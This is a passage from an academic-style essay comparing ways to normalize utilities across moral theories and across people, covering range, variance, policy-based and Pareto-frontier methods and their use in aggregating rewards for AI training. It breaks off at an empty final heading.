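B is better than A on R and T, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. In a choice between B and C, C is better on R and S and wins by 0.7 to 0.3. In a choice between A and C, A is better on S and T and wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The person should therefore choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

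A fixed reference set removes the cycle. If it contains A, B and C with equal probabilities, all three theories get the same weight under any of the statistics, because each theory assigns the scores 0, 1 and 2 once. The expected scores are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C now beats A even when B is unavailable.

This cycle has the same structure as the majority cycle behind Arrow's theorem, but it occurs in one person's choices. It can also occur in AI training if rewards are normalized over groups of two sampled responses.

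Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the cycle as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. How bad the cycle is depends partly on whether others could exploit it. Someone with these preferences might trade A for B, B for C, and then C for a slightly worse version of A. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that arguments from exploitation succeed, citing work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed on how people with cyclic preferences can avoid being exploited. Gustafsson (2022) rejects this defense in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* because he thinks a minimal amount of reasoning backward from the last trade defeats it.

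MacAskill and colleagues also consider the worry that menu-dependent rules reward tactical voting, as when Ana understates her dislike of C. They point out that theories aren't agents and can't misreport, so a decision-maker who misstated a theory's ranking would deceive only herself. This part of their defense of narrow methods does not apply to people.

### What is at stake in each decision

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give more weight to the argument that one decision can matter more than another on the same theory. Whether to tell a lie might matter little on utilitarianism but a great deal on Kantianism. Narrow methods cannot represent this difference because they rescale every decision to the same size. Sepielli's *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) had already made a similar objection to Lockhart's rule.

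In this invented example, a person has equal credence in Kantianism and utilitarianism and expects to face two kinds of decision equally often. Each decision has two options, and the theories disagree about which is better.

| | Gap between the options on Kantianism | Gap between the options on utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about lying | 10 | 1 |
| Decisions about charity | 1 | 10 |

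A narrow method gives a tie every time. If the person becomes slightly more confident in utilitarianism, utilitarianism wins every time, even when the Kantian objection to a lie is very strong and the benefit of the lie is tiny. A broad version of range normalization divides each theory's scores by that theory's average range, which is 5.5 for both. In decisions about lying, the Kantian gap becomes 1.82 and the utilitarian gap 0.18, so the person tells the truth. In decisions about charity, utilitarianism wins by the same margin.

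*Moral Uncertainty*, which shares two of its three authors with the paper and came out in the same year, tentatively favors narrow methods. MacAskill and colleagues reply to the argument from stakes that they normalize only theories that are not truly comparable. For such theories, there is no fact about whether a decision matters more on one than on the other, so a narrow method cannot get that fact wrong. But Kantianism can imply that one lie is much worse than another without any comparison to utilitarianism, and narrow methods discard this information too.

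Broad methods let a theory count for more in some decisions than in others, but not for more overall. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a religion modeled on a film character, which teaches people to take it easy. Baker thinks this person should devote far more resources to helping others than to bowling, but normalization gives the two outlooks equal influence overall.

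Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this drawback because normalization prevents an improbable theory from dominating simply by assigning enormous values. They imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining credence to a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Without normalization, if the two theories agree about the value of a life, that small credence is enough to forbid lying even to save billions of people. Baker agrees that normalization prevents this, but wants a method that also respects real differences in stakes, and doubts that maximizing an expected value can achieve both.

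### Why broad methods need a prior

In the example, the two kinds of decision were equally common. Suppose instead that 90% of the person's decisions are about lying. The average range becomes 9.1 on Kantianism and 1.9 on utilitarianism. Suppose also that a third kind of decision, too rare to affect the averages, has a gap of 4 on Kantianism and 2 on utilitarianism. With the original frequencies, its normalized gaps are 0.73 and 0.36, so Kantianism prevails, but with the new frequencies they are 0.44 and 1.05, so utilitarianism prevails.

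A broad method therefore requires a reference measure over decisions. Even range normalization, which needs no probabilities within a single set of options, needs them to average the range over many sets. The more common a kind of decision is, the less weight goes to the theories on which such decisions matter most. Ana and Ben lost influence in the same way, because they strongly disliked a response in the reference set.

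Normalizing by variance also requires probabilities for the options within each set, because otherwise the variance depends on how finely the options are divided. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which four options score 18, 16, 6 and 0 under one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 under another, so both variances are 54. Suppose the last option turns out to be two options that differ in no morally relevant way, like flicking a switch to the left or to the right. If all five options count equally, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses about 5% of its weight relative to the first. The solution is to split the last option's original probability of 1/4 between its two versions, which keeps both variances at 54.

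Assigning probabilities to options also helps with theories that have no best or worst option. Under total utilitarianism, adding another happy person always improves a world. Such a theory has no maximum, so range normalization can't be applied to it, but its variance can still be finite if very good and very bad options are improbable enough.

A person's current expectations are the obvious source for the probabilities, but they change as the person learns and makes decisions. Taking a job that involves frequent temptations to lie could raise the expected share of decisions about lying from 50% to 90%. The person would then reverse their verdict on the third kind of decision without changing their mind about morality. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that people who normalize this way might have to choose an option knowing that they would then wish they had chosen another.

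They therefore use the person's fundamental prior, the probability the person would give to each possible set of options before learning anything about the world. This prior never changes, so the weights don't change either. They average over sets of options instead of pooling every conceivable option because, on many moral views, how choiceworthy an option is depends on what else is available, as in Sen's example of taking the last apple in a basket.

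If each person's rewards were normalized using that person's own prior, everybody would have a different reference measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a single shared prior is needed anyway, because coherent group preferences can conflict with unanimous ones when people disagree about probabilities, as Brandl's gamble illustrated.

The fundamental prior is hard to use in practice because it requires at least a rough idea of where an option falls among all the options one could ever have faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that people often won't know this and that narrow methods are much easier to apply. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which is a separate question from how people should try to make choices. MacAskill and colleagues give more importance to practical guidance, which is one of their two main reasons for preferring narrow methods.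 The other is that they think narrow methods work better with theories on which some options cannot be compared at all. Developers who combine people's rewards need actual numbers, so they would have to replace the fundamental prior with something they can measure or sample from.

### Which statistic gives equal say

Normalizing either within one decision or across all decisions still requires choosing what to equalize. Sen argued that the 0–1 rule is no fairer than a scale on which each person's lowest score is 0 and their scores add up to 1. When everyone has the same number of alternatives, Sen's scale equalizes the distance from the mean to the minimum. Sepielli asked why Lockhart didn't equalize the distance from the mean to the maximum.

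Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the person's decisions. The principle is still vague, but it rules out Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives. Suppose one theory rates nine out of ten options at 1 and the tenth at 0, while another rates nine at 0 and the tenth at 1. These theories are mirror images, so they should have equal weight. The distance from the mean to the maximum is 0.1 for the theory with one terrible option and 0.9 for the theory with one excellent option, so equalizing that distance gives the first theory nine times as much weight. Equalizing the distance from the mean to the minimum does the reverse. Equalizing the range or the variance gives both theories equal weight.

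Range has a different problem, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate with the example of Sophie. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which options are either permissible or absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the absolutist objection to lying as large as the difference between the best and worst utilitarian outcomes.

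If Sophie's family counts as four happy lives, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving them is worth only 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range. She should then tell the murderer the truth even if her credence in absolutism is 0.000001%, because that is still 50 times the utilitarian gain.

Variance normalization reduces this imbalance because it takes account of how options are spread across each theory's scale. The absolutist theory puts many options at each end of its scale, so its standard deviation is large relative to its range. If nearly all options are close to the middle of the utilitarian scale, utilitarianism's standard deviation is small relative to its range, and its ordinary differences get more weight than under range normalization. Whether they get enough weight for Sophie to be allowed to lie to save her family depends on the prior. Suppose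 half of all options are absolutely wrong on the absolutist theory, and Sophie has 1% credence in that theory. For her to be allowed to lie, utilitarianism's standard deviation would have to be less than about a hundred-millionth of its range. The prior would then have to give each of the two extreme outcomes a probability below about 2 in 10 quadrillion.

Two other statistics handle these cases about as well as variance. One is the average distance from the median option, and the other is the average distance between two randomly chosen options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think intuitions about cases can decide between the three, so they offer two mathematical arguments.

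### Distance from indifference

A theory that scores all options equally cannot affect any decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose measuring a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being equal. If there are n options, a theory's scores define a point in n-dimensional space, and the theories that score all options equally lie on a straight line. The nearest point on that line is the one where every option gets the theory's mean score. The straight-line distance to that point is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean, so it is proportional to the standard deviation. Giving theories equal influence then means equalizing their variances.

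The result depends on how one measures distance. For example, one theory might divide four equally weighted options into two groups, as Sophie's absolutist theory does, while another rates one of them very good, one very bad and two in the middle.

| Distance from indifference | Scores 0, 0, 1, 1 | Scores 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | Statistic it equalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | Range |
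| Straight-line distance | 1 | 0.71 | Variance |
| Sum of the differences | 2 | 1 | Average distance from the median |

Equalizing the largest difference leaves both theories as they are. Equalizing the sum doubles the relative weight of the theory with outliers, and equalizing the straight-line distance raises it by about 41%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space equally, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct. The argument excludes the proposals of Sen and Sepielli, which don't correspond to any natural distance, but it doesn't exclude range.

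### Voting power

The other argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the probability that a person's vote will decide an election when nothing is known about how others will vote. Suppose the theories a person believes in together favor option B over option A by some unknown margin. The person's confidence in a theory on which A is better than B by g then rises by a small amount p. This shifts the balance toward A by about p × g. The choice changes only if B's lead was smaller than that, so for small p the probability of a change is proportional to g.

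If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, theories should have the same average distance between two randomly chosen options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that this ignores how much each change matters, since getting one's way about a pinprick is worth less than getting one's way about a million deaths. The probability that a theory changes the decision is proportional to g, and the change is an improvement of g according to that theory, so the expected improvement is proportional to g². The average squared difference between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected improvement means equalizing the variance.

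Measuring the improvement requires a unit for each theory, which normalization was supposed to provide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require that the same normalization be used to make decisions and to measure improvements. They prove that variance is the only statistic that satisfies this requirement and gives every theory the same expected improvement.

The proof makes assumptions about two priors, one over the decisions the person might face and the other over the combined scores of all the theories. The combined scores must be spread smoothly over the possibilities. If they were almost certain to be tied, for example, the slightest extra credence in any theory would settle everything, and the rate of change would be undefined. A boundedness condition ensures that the averages over decisions are finite. The remaining assumptions express ignorance:

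- Relabeling the options does not change the probabilities of the combined scores.
- Almost no combination of scores has a probability density of zero.
- Whether an option appears in a decision is independent of which other options appear.

The independence assumption is hard to reconcile with real decisions, where certain options tend to be available together. For example, anyone who has the option of lying to a murderer also has the option of telling him the truth.

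The relabeling assumption matters more for Ana and Ben. It implies that every option is equally likely to win. But C and D were never going to win, so Ana's strong dislike of C and Ben's of D could not have changed a decision in the way the argument requires, yet both dislikes still contribute fully to the variance. Someone who knows which options have a real chance of winning cannot use this argument to show that equal variance over all the options gives equal say.

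Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude in their introduction that variance is the best statistic to equalize. It is the only one that both arguments support, and in each case it follows from what they consider the most natural assumptions. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, but they agree that equal say matters if normalization is only a way to prevent fanatical theories from dominating, or to reach a decision between theories that cannot be compared.

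### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson argues that variance normalization over the available options can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory they believe in, than another series they could have made. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2. They know a new argument is about to raise their credence in one of them to 60%, but they don't know which. They will then choose between Up and Down.

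| | If the argument favors T1 | If the argument favors T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 on T1, 1 on T2 | 1 on T1, 5 on T2 |
| Down | 4 on both theories | 4 on both theories |

With only two options, variance normalization again follows the more credible theory, so the person chooses Up in both cases. If T1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the new argument will favor T1 and a 40% chance that it will favor T2, so always choosing Up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing Down is worth 4. The same calculation holds if T2 is true. The person has therefore followed the worse plan whichever theory is right, and showing this requires no comparison between the theories' units.

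This example may seem contrived because the news about morality also determines which decision the person faces. Gustafsson gives another version in which a separate chance event, like a coin toss, determines this instead. In each decision, a safe option is worth 6 on both theories, and a risky one is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other. With the same shift to 60%, following the more credible theory is worth 5.3 on either theory, and always choosing the safe option is worth 6.

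One could avoid this result by normalizing over all the plans available at the start. Gustafsson objects that the right choice would then depend on options that are no longer available, and he sees no reason why the starting point should matter so much for later choices.

He also notes that a person who keeps the same exchange rate between the theories throughout will always avoid such plans, even if the rate is arbitrary. Broad variance normalization with a fixed prior gives a constant exchange rate, so the objection from sequences of choices doesn't apply to it. Gustafsson still rejects it because he finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on their past priors. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato, who criticized *Moral Uncertainty* for adding a probability measure over options without justifying it. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected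 moral value may still be the best approach, even though its exchange rates are partly arbitrary.

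## Armstrong's proposal: normalizing over every policy an agent could follow

Gustafsson considered plans as a possible reference set, and AI researchers call such plans policies. A policy specifies what an agent will do in every situation it might meet. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic one can choose at random. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses all the deterministic policies open to an agent as the reference set, because the agent really controls only its policy. Each utility function scores a policy by the expected utility of following it.

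Armstrong developed these ideas with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, whose *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favors normalizing by variance because this gives everyone equal say. Armstrong writes about a single agent that is unsure which utility function is right, but the arithmetic is the same for Ana and Ben.

Scoring policies instead of every conceivable outcome reduces the distortion from some extreme outcomes. Suppose Ana gives a flood a utility of −1,000. If no policy affects the chance of a flood, the possibility of one lowers every policy's score equally and leaves the range of her scores unchanged. If the agent's choices can move that chance between 0 and 1%, the flood adds at most 10 to the range.

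### Five ways to set the scale

Armstrong compares five methods, each of which sets a different measure of spread to 1.

| Method | What it sets to 1 |
|---|---|
| Min-max (range normalization) | Best policy minus worst |
| Mean-max | Best policy minus the average |
| Min-mean | Average minus the worst policy |
| Variance | Variance across policies |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two randomly chosen policies |

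Every normalization method except min-max needs a reference measure, which is a probability distribution over policies. Armstrong mostly gives every policy the same probability, though he suggests that the probabilities could depend on how complex a policy is.

Armstrong finds the meaning of mean-max most appealing. It measures the difference between the average utility, which a randomly chosen policy would achieve, and the best. An agent with a single utility function has the job of moving the outcome from the average to the best, and an agent acting at random would gain the same amount by learning its utility function. Min-max measures the distance from dystopia to utopia, but Armstrong doesn't see why the dystopia should matter and worries that including it invites extortion. He sees no meaning in min-mean and says he doesn't fully understand the case for variance.

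All five methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives and can reward misreporting, but they differ on three other properties.

| Method | Same scale for a function and its negative | Unaffected by copies of a policy | Unaffected by details nobody cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | No | No | Yes |
| Min-mean | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
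| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |

Armstrong says the work failed in one sense, because no method was clearly better than the others in every way. But he was surprised that min-max, which he considers the crudest method, had all three properties.

### Adding a second copy of a policy

Armstrong shows the effect of copies with an example that also applies to Ana and Ben. Both dislike policy 1. Ana likes policy 2 best, and Ben likes policy 3 best.

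| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The two people's scores have the same spread on every measure, so policies 2 and 3 tie. We then add a fourth policy that both people score the same as policy 3, and give all four policies the same probability.

| Method | Each person's spread before | Ana's spread after | Ben's spread after | Result after |
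|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Mean-max | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Policy 3 wins |
| Min-mean | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | Policy 2 wins |
| Variance (standard deviation) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.83 | Policy 2 wins |
| Mean difference | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.88 | Policy 2 wins |

The copy raises Ben's average, which narrows the gap between that average and his favorite. Under mean-max, this increases his weight and policy 3 wins. Under variance, Ana's weight grows because the copy is close to the middle of her scale, while Ben's falls slightly because the copy is at the top of his, and policy 3 loses. Whoever decides how finely to divide the policies can therefore decide the outcome.

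Splitting policy 3's original probability between the two copies, as in the light-switch example, restores the tie, but only if someone has recognized them as copies.

### Details nobody cares about

Armstrong's other test concerns information that makes no difference to anyone. Suppose an agent will face one of two situations with equal probability, and each offers two actions. In the first, Ana prefers one action by 2 points and Ben prefers the other by 1. In the second, Ana's preference is worth 1 point and Ben's is worth 2. Across the four possible policies, each person's expected scores have a range of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.56, so Ana and Ben have equal weight.

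Now suppose the second situation involves a written proposal, which is equally likely to be in blue or black ink. Neither person cares about the color, but the agent's choice could depend on it, so there are now eight policies. Ana's range is still ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 1.5, and Ben's is also 1.5. But their standard deviations fall to 0.53 and 0.43, so normalizing by standard deviation gives Ben 22% more weight than Ana. Normalizing by mean difference gives him 27% more.

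This happens because a randomly chosen policy makes a separate choice for each color. Its good and bad choices partly cancel out, which reduces the variance from the second situation, where Ben has more at stake. Dividing probability among copies doesn't solve this problem, because a policy that treats blue and black proposals differently isn't a copy of any of the original four.

Armstrong considers this a serious flaw in variance and mean difference. There are always more such details, like the exact color of a distant star or the height of the next animal the agent sees. Anyone using a method that is sensitive to them cannot ignore the irrelevant parts of the world when calculating weights.

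### Remote possibilities and random baselines

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that min-max lets very remote possibilities determine what the agent does. It also gives overwhelming weight to a theory on which nothing is very bad. Armstrong replied that the method uses the worst expected utility of any policy, which is less extreme than the worst thing that could happen. Using expected utility helps with the flood, which the agent can barely influence, but helps less with harm the agent could cause deliberately. A more capable agent has worse policies available, and min-max reduces the weight of the people who most dread them, even if the agent would never follow them.

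The commenter suggested giving a dollar the same value under every theory, since most decisions concern small changes from the present, but then noticed a flaw. If an extra dollar is worth more under a theory when less money is allocated to that theory, cutting the allocation reduces the theory's weight, which leads to further cuts. The commenter still thought the method reasonable for learning people's values, though not for moral uncertainty.

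Another reply pointed out that nobody can list all the policies in a realistic problem, and that an adversary might exploit any attempt to do so. Even the small simulation in *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), with 243 possible states and 6 actions, has 6²⁴³ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁸⁹. The commenter recommended variance because a random sample is enough to estimate it. A sample would almost never include the best or worst policy, although in a problem this small a planning algorithm can find both directly.

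Sampling still requires deciding which policies are equally likely. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong explains why he no longer trusts a uniformly random policy as the baseline for mean-max. If option A leads to twenty further choices and option B leads to none, a random policy could give A a probability of 1/2 or 20/21, depending on how one counts. A random policy also includes options that an agent would not choose under any plausible utility function.

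He replaces it with a random dictator, an idea from a reply to his earlier post. The agent imagines picking one of the utility functions at random and following the policy that is best for it. Each function is then divided by

(expected utility of its own best policy) − (expected utility under the random dictator)

With the rewards for responses A to D given earlier, Ana's favorite is A and Ben's is B. The random dictator gives Ana an average of 1 and Ben an average of 1.5, so Ana's divisor is 2 − 1 = 1 and Ben's is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A and B tie. C and D have no effect because they are nobody's favorite, and adding copies of a response has no effect either.

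The disadvantage is that popular preferences count twice. Suppose 90% of people want policy 2 and 10% want policy 3, and everyone scores their favorite 1 and the other 0. The random dictator gives the majority 0.9 on average, so each of their scores is divided by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. It gives the minority 0.1 on average, so their scores are divided by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Each majority member therefore has nine times the weight of a minority member, and there are nine times as many of them, so the majority counts 81 times as much. Armstrong recognized this problem but found that the obvious fixes made the weights change abruptly in some cases.

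Weights based on policies also depend on what the agent believes when it calculates them. A commenter gave the example of an agent that is unsure how large the universe is. If it fixes the weights and then learns that the universe is larger than expected, it will devote almost all its effort to total utilitarianism, because the stakes under that theory are now much higher. If the universe turns out to be smaller than expected, it will devote almost none of its effort to total utilitarianism.

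### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues measure policies by volume instead of counting them. They describe each policy by how often it has the agent take each action in each state. These frequencies define a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points for all policies, including stochastic ones, fill a shape with flat sides. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so a flat cut through the shape separates the policies the person finds worse than a given policy from the rest. The given policy's rank for that person is the share of the volume on the worse side.

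Ranks don't depend on the zero or unit of anyone's rewards, so Alamdari and colleagues can apply voting rules to them. One is the Borda count, the points method that Arrow's club used, which here adds up each policy's ranks. Another picks the policy whose lowest rank among all the people is highest. They prove that some policy always ranks above at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, for everyone. The policy at the shape's center of gravity does this, because any flat cut through the center of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least that share on each side. But that policy doesn't depend on what people want, so Alamdari and colleagues search for a better one.

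Bad alternatives still influence the result when we use ranks. Suppose an agent can choose any mixture of responses A, B and C. Ana prefers B to 80% of these mixtures by volume, because C is so bad for her. The Borda counts are then 1.8 for B and 1 for A, the same values as under range normalization.

Copies also affect measurements by volume. Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right, and Ana wants left while Ben wants right. Going left half the time gives both people a rank of 50%. If there are two equivalent ways of going left, the policy that gives Ana and Ben equal ranks goes left about 71% of the time. Using volume does remove one kind of duplicate, because policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same frequencies and so occupy the same point.

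Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules in the simulation with 243 states, in which an agent monitors five warehouses and can inspect one at a time. They estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies. When five people each cared about a different warehouse, adding up their rewards gave a Gini index of 0.44 (0 means everyone does equally well), while both rank-based rules gave about 0.02. With ten people who cared about random subsets of the warehouses, adding up rewards gave 0.20, the Borda count 0.10 and the other rank-based rule 0.06.

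The experiment multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, so these results show how badly unscaled rewards can distort a sum. They are much weaker evidence against range normalization, because none of the rules tested maximized a sum of range-normalized rewards. Alamdari and colleagues themselves range-normalized rewards over all policies to calculate the Gini figures.

### Dividing by an expert's own return

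A much smaller reference set contains one policy per person. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) train an agent on demonstrations by several experts. For each expert, an algorithm infers a reward function from the demonstrations and trains a policy that imitates the expert. They then divide each reward function by the absolute value of its imitation policy's return, which is the total reward the policy is expected to collect.

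This is easy to calculate, because the imitation policies already exist, and no terrible policy can affect it. But it measures the distance from zero to the expert's return, so it depends on where zero is. Suppose Ana's policy always produces A and Ben's always produces B. The divisors are 2 and 3, and A and B tie. If Ana's inferred rewards were all 8 points higher, her preferences would be the same, but her divisor would be 10 and B would win by 1.8 to 1. Adding C to the reference set has the same result, because the higher rewards put C at zero for Ana. An expert whose return was close to zero would get enormous weight.

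The consequences are milder in MORAL than in a plain sum. After scaling the rewards, the system learns a weight for each one by asking someone to compare pairs of the agent's behaviors. Peschl and colleagues scale the rewards mainly so that a single answer doesn't rule out too many possible weights. In one simulated emergency, the agent had to rescue six people and spend time putting out a fire. After 25 comparisons, it saved 5.76 people on average and still spent more than half its time on the fire. How much influence each expert has therefore depends largely on the answers to the comparisons, while the scaling affects where the search for weights starts and how quickly it moves.

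### Near-duplicate responses in reward learning

Copies are a practical problem for language models, which often express the same answer in many slightly different ways. These copies can distort rewards even before normalization. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the usual method of fitting one reward function to everyone's comparisons, with a penalty on large rewards. This method ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the dataset, so the ranking depends on which responses the dataset contains and how many copies there are of each.

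For example, suppose 70% of people rank three responses in the order J, K, L and the other 30% rank them K, L, J. If we count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win, J's average win rate is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.63 and K's is (0.3 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.60. If the dataset contains two copies of L, J's rate becomes 0.65 and K's becomes 0.70. K now has the higher reward, even though 70% of people prefer J.

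Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response similar enough to an existing one changes every reward by an arbitrarily small amount, and the two similar responses get nearly the same reward. They prove that the usual method fails this test, even with accurate win rates for every pair of responses.

A rule can ignore exact copies and still fail such a test. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, a rule that chooses a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Exact copies don't affect it, but near-copies can, however close they are. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) finds a similar weakness in three voting rules that are unaffected by perfect clones, meaning candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. With four or more candidates, a few voters who don't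 rank the clones together can be enough to break this guarantee. But in data from Scottish local elections, small juries and figure skating, the closer a candidate was to being a perfect clone of another, the less likely removing that candidate was to change the result.

Range normalization is not very sensitive to near-copies of existing responses. If Ana's reward for a new response is within 0.1 of her reward for an existing one, adding the new response extends her range by at most 0.1.

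To make reward learning robust, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) changes the weights as follows:

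| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two similar responses have a combined weight of 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if no person's reward changes too sharply between similar responses. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) develops a general theory of such weights, which could also stop near-identical tasks from dominating an AI benchmark.

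Procaccia and colleagues also tried their method on descriptions of Paris. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of people with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. With the usual method, descriptions featuring romance had the highest average reward, but after near-copies were added to the dataset, descriptions featuring art did. With the weighted method, the averages barely changed. The example shows that near-copies can change the result, but Procaccia and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how often this happens, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct groups.

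The same weights could serve as a reference measure for variance normalization, so that near-copies of a response would share its probability. But Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how one represents responses, measures the distance between them and defines the space of possible responses. In the Paris experiment, each description was represented by a long list of numbers produced by another model, and the space was a cube with one dimension for each number. Most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to any text. A response can therefore get a large weight because it is next to a large empty region, whether or not anyone would want to read it.

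## Gonczarowski and Segev: counting only undominated outcomes

People's own preferences can also determine which alternatives belong in the reference set. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) keep range normalization but measure each person's range only over the Pareto frontier. An outcome is on the frontier if no other outcome or lottery is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

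Including lotteries removes more outcomes. Suppose response F is worth 1 to Ana, 0 to Ben and 1 to a third person, Carla, while G is worth 0, 1 and 0.9, and H is worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Neither F nor G is better than H for all three people, but a coin toss between F and G is, so H is off the frontier and Carla's range is 0.1 instead of 1.

Write bestᵢ and worstᵢ for person i's highest and lowest rewards on the frontier. With n people, the average normalized welfare of a response y is

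V(y) = (1/n) × the sum over all i of (rᵢ(y) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

and the loss from choosing y is

loss(y) = (the highest V of any alternative) − V(y)

Gonczarowski and Segev call this the frontier-normalized loss in average welfare, or FLAW. They still score outcomes off the frontier, and these scores can be negative.

### The earlier examples

In Arrow's three-person example, everyone likes z least, so z is never on the frontier. The ranges over x and y are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and x wins by 2 to 1 whether or not z is available.

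Both Ana and Ben prefer B to C and A to D, so C and D are off the frontier. The ranges therefore depend only on A (worth 2 to Ana and 0 to Ben) and B (worth 0 to Ana and 3 to Ben). Whether we add C or D, the ranges stay at 2 for Ana and 3 for Ben, and A and B tie. C scores −4 for Ana and 1/3 for Ben, which gives it a loss of 2.33.

The rule avoids Arrow's reversal, but it does so by always choosing the outcome the majority prefers, as range normalization does whenever only two outcomes set the scale.

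When there are two people and each has a single favorite, the frontier rule gives them the same relative weights as Armstrong's random-dictator method. Ana's lowest point on the frontier is her reward for Ben's favorite, so her range is twice the divisor that Armstrong would use, and the same is true for Ben. In larger groups the methods can differ. In the example where 90% of people wanted one policy and 10% wanted another, everyone's range on the frontier is 1, so the majority counts nine times as much as the minority, compared with 81 times under Armstrong's method.

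### Six axioms and what they leave open

Gonczarowski and Segev derive FLAW from six requirements for a measure of loss:

- If everyone finds x at least as good as y, then x has no greater loss than y, and it has a smaller loss if anyone strictly prefers it.
- Exchanging preferences between people changes nothing.
- The loss from a lottery is the average loss from its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
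- Removing alternatives does not change the difference in loss between any two that remain, provided that everyone's best outcome and worst undominated outcome are still as good for them as before.
- If several separate groups with the same preferences face the same choice, the difference in loss between giving them all x and giving them all y is the same as for one group.
- At least one alternative has zero loss.

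Gonczarowski and Segev prove that only FLAW satisfies all six axioms, apart from the choice of unit, which must be the same in every situation. If we drop any one axiom, other measures also satisfy the remaining five. The theorem excludes situations in which somebody is indifferent among all the outcomes on the frontier, because that person's range would be zero.

The proof begins much like Harsanyi's argument. The requirements about unanimous preferences, lotteries and zero loss imply that loss is the shortfall from the highest weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights that could still differ between situations. To determine these weights, Gonczarowski and Segev construct a standard situation in which each person has one alternative that is best for them and worst for everyone else, and another alternative is worst for everyone. They add these alternatives to any other situation,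 setting "best" and "worst" to each person's highest and lowest utilities on the frontier. The additions don't change those extremes, so by the fourth axiom the weights on the normalized scales must match those in the standard situation. Symmetry between people makes the weights equal, and the axiom about separate groups extends the same unit to groups of every size.

The fourth axiom therefore determines the reference set. Gonczarowski and Segev point out that if it instead required each person's worst outcome among all outcomes, including dominated ones, to stay the same, the proof would lead to relative utilitarianism. Someone who thinks dominated outcomes should affect the weights can accept the other five axioms and reject this one.

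Their main argument for the frontier is that it contains exactly the outcomes that would have the highest total under some choice of scales for people's utilities. Neither C nor D could have the highest total, however we weighted Ana's rewards against Ben's. Leaving out such outcomes also avoids having to decide whether the alternatives should include a catastrophe that is worst for everyone, such as the death of the whole society.

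### What the 28% bound means

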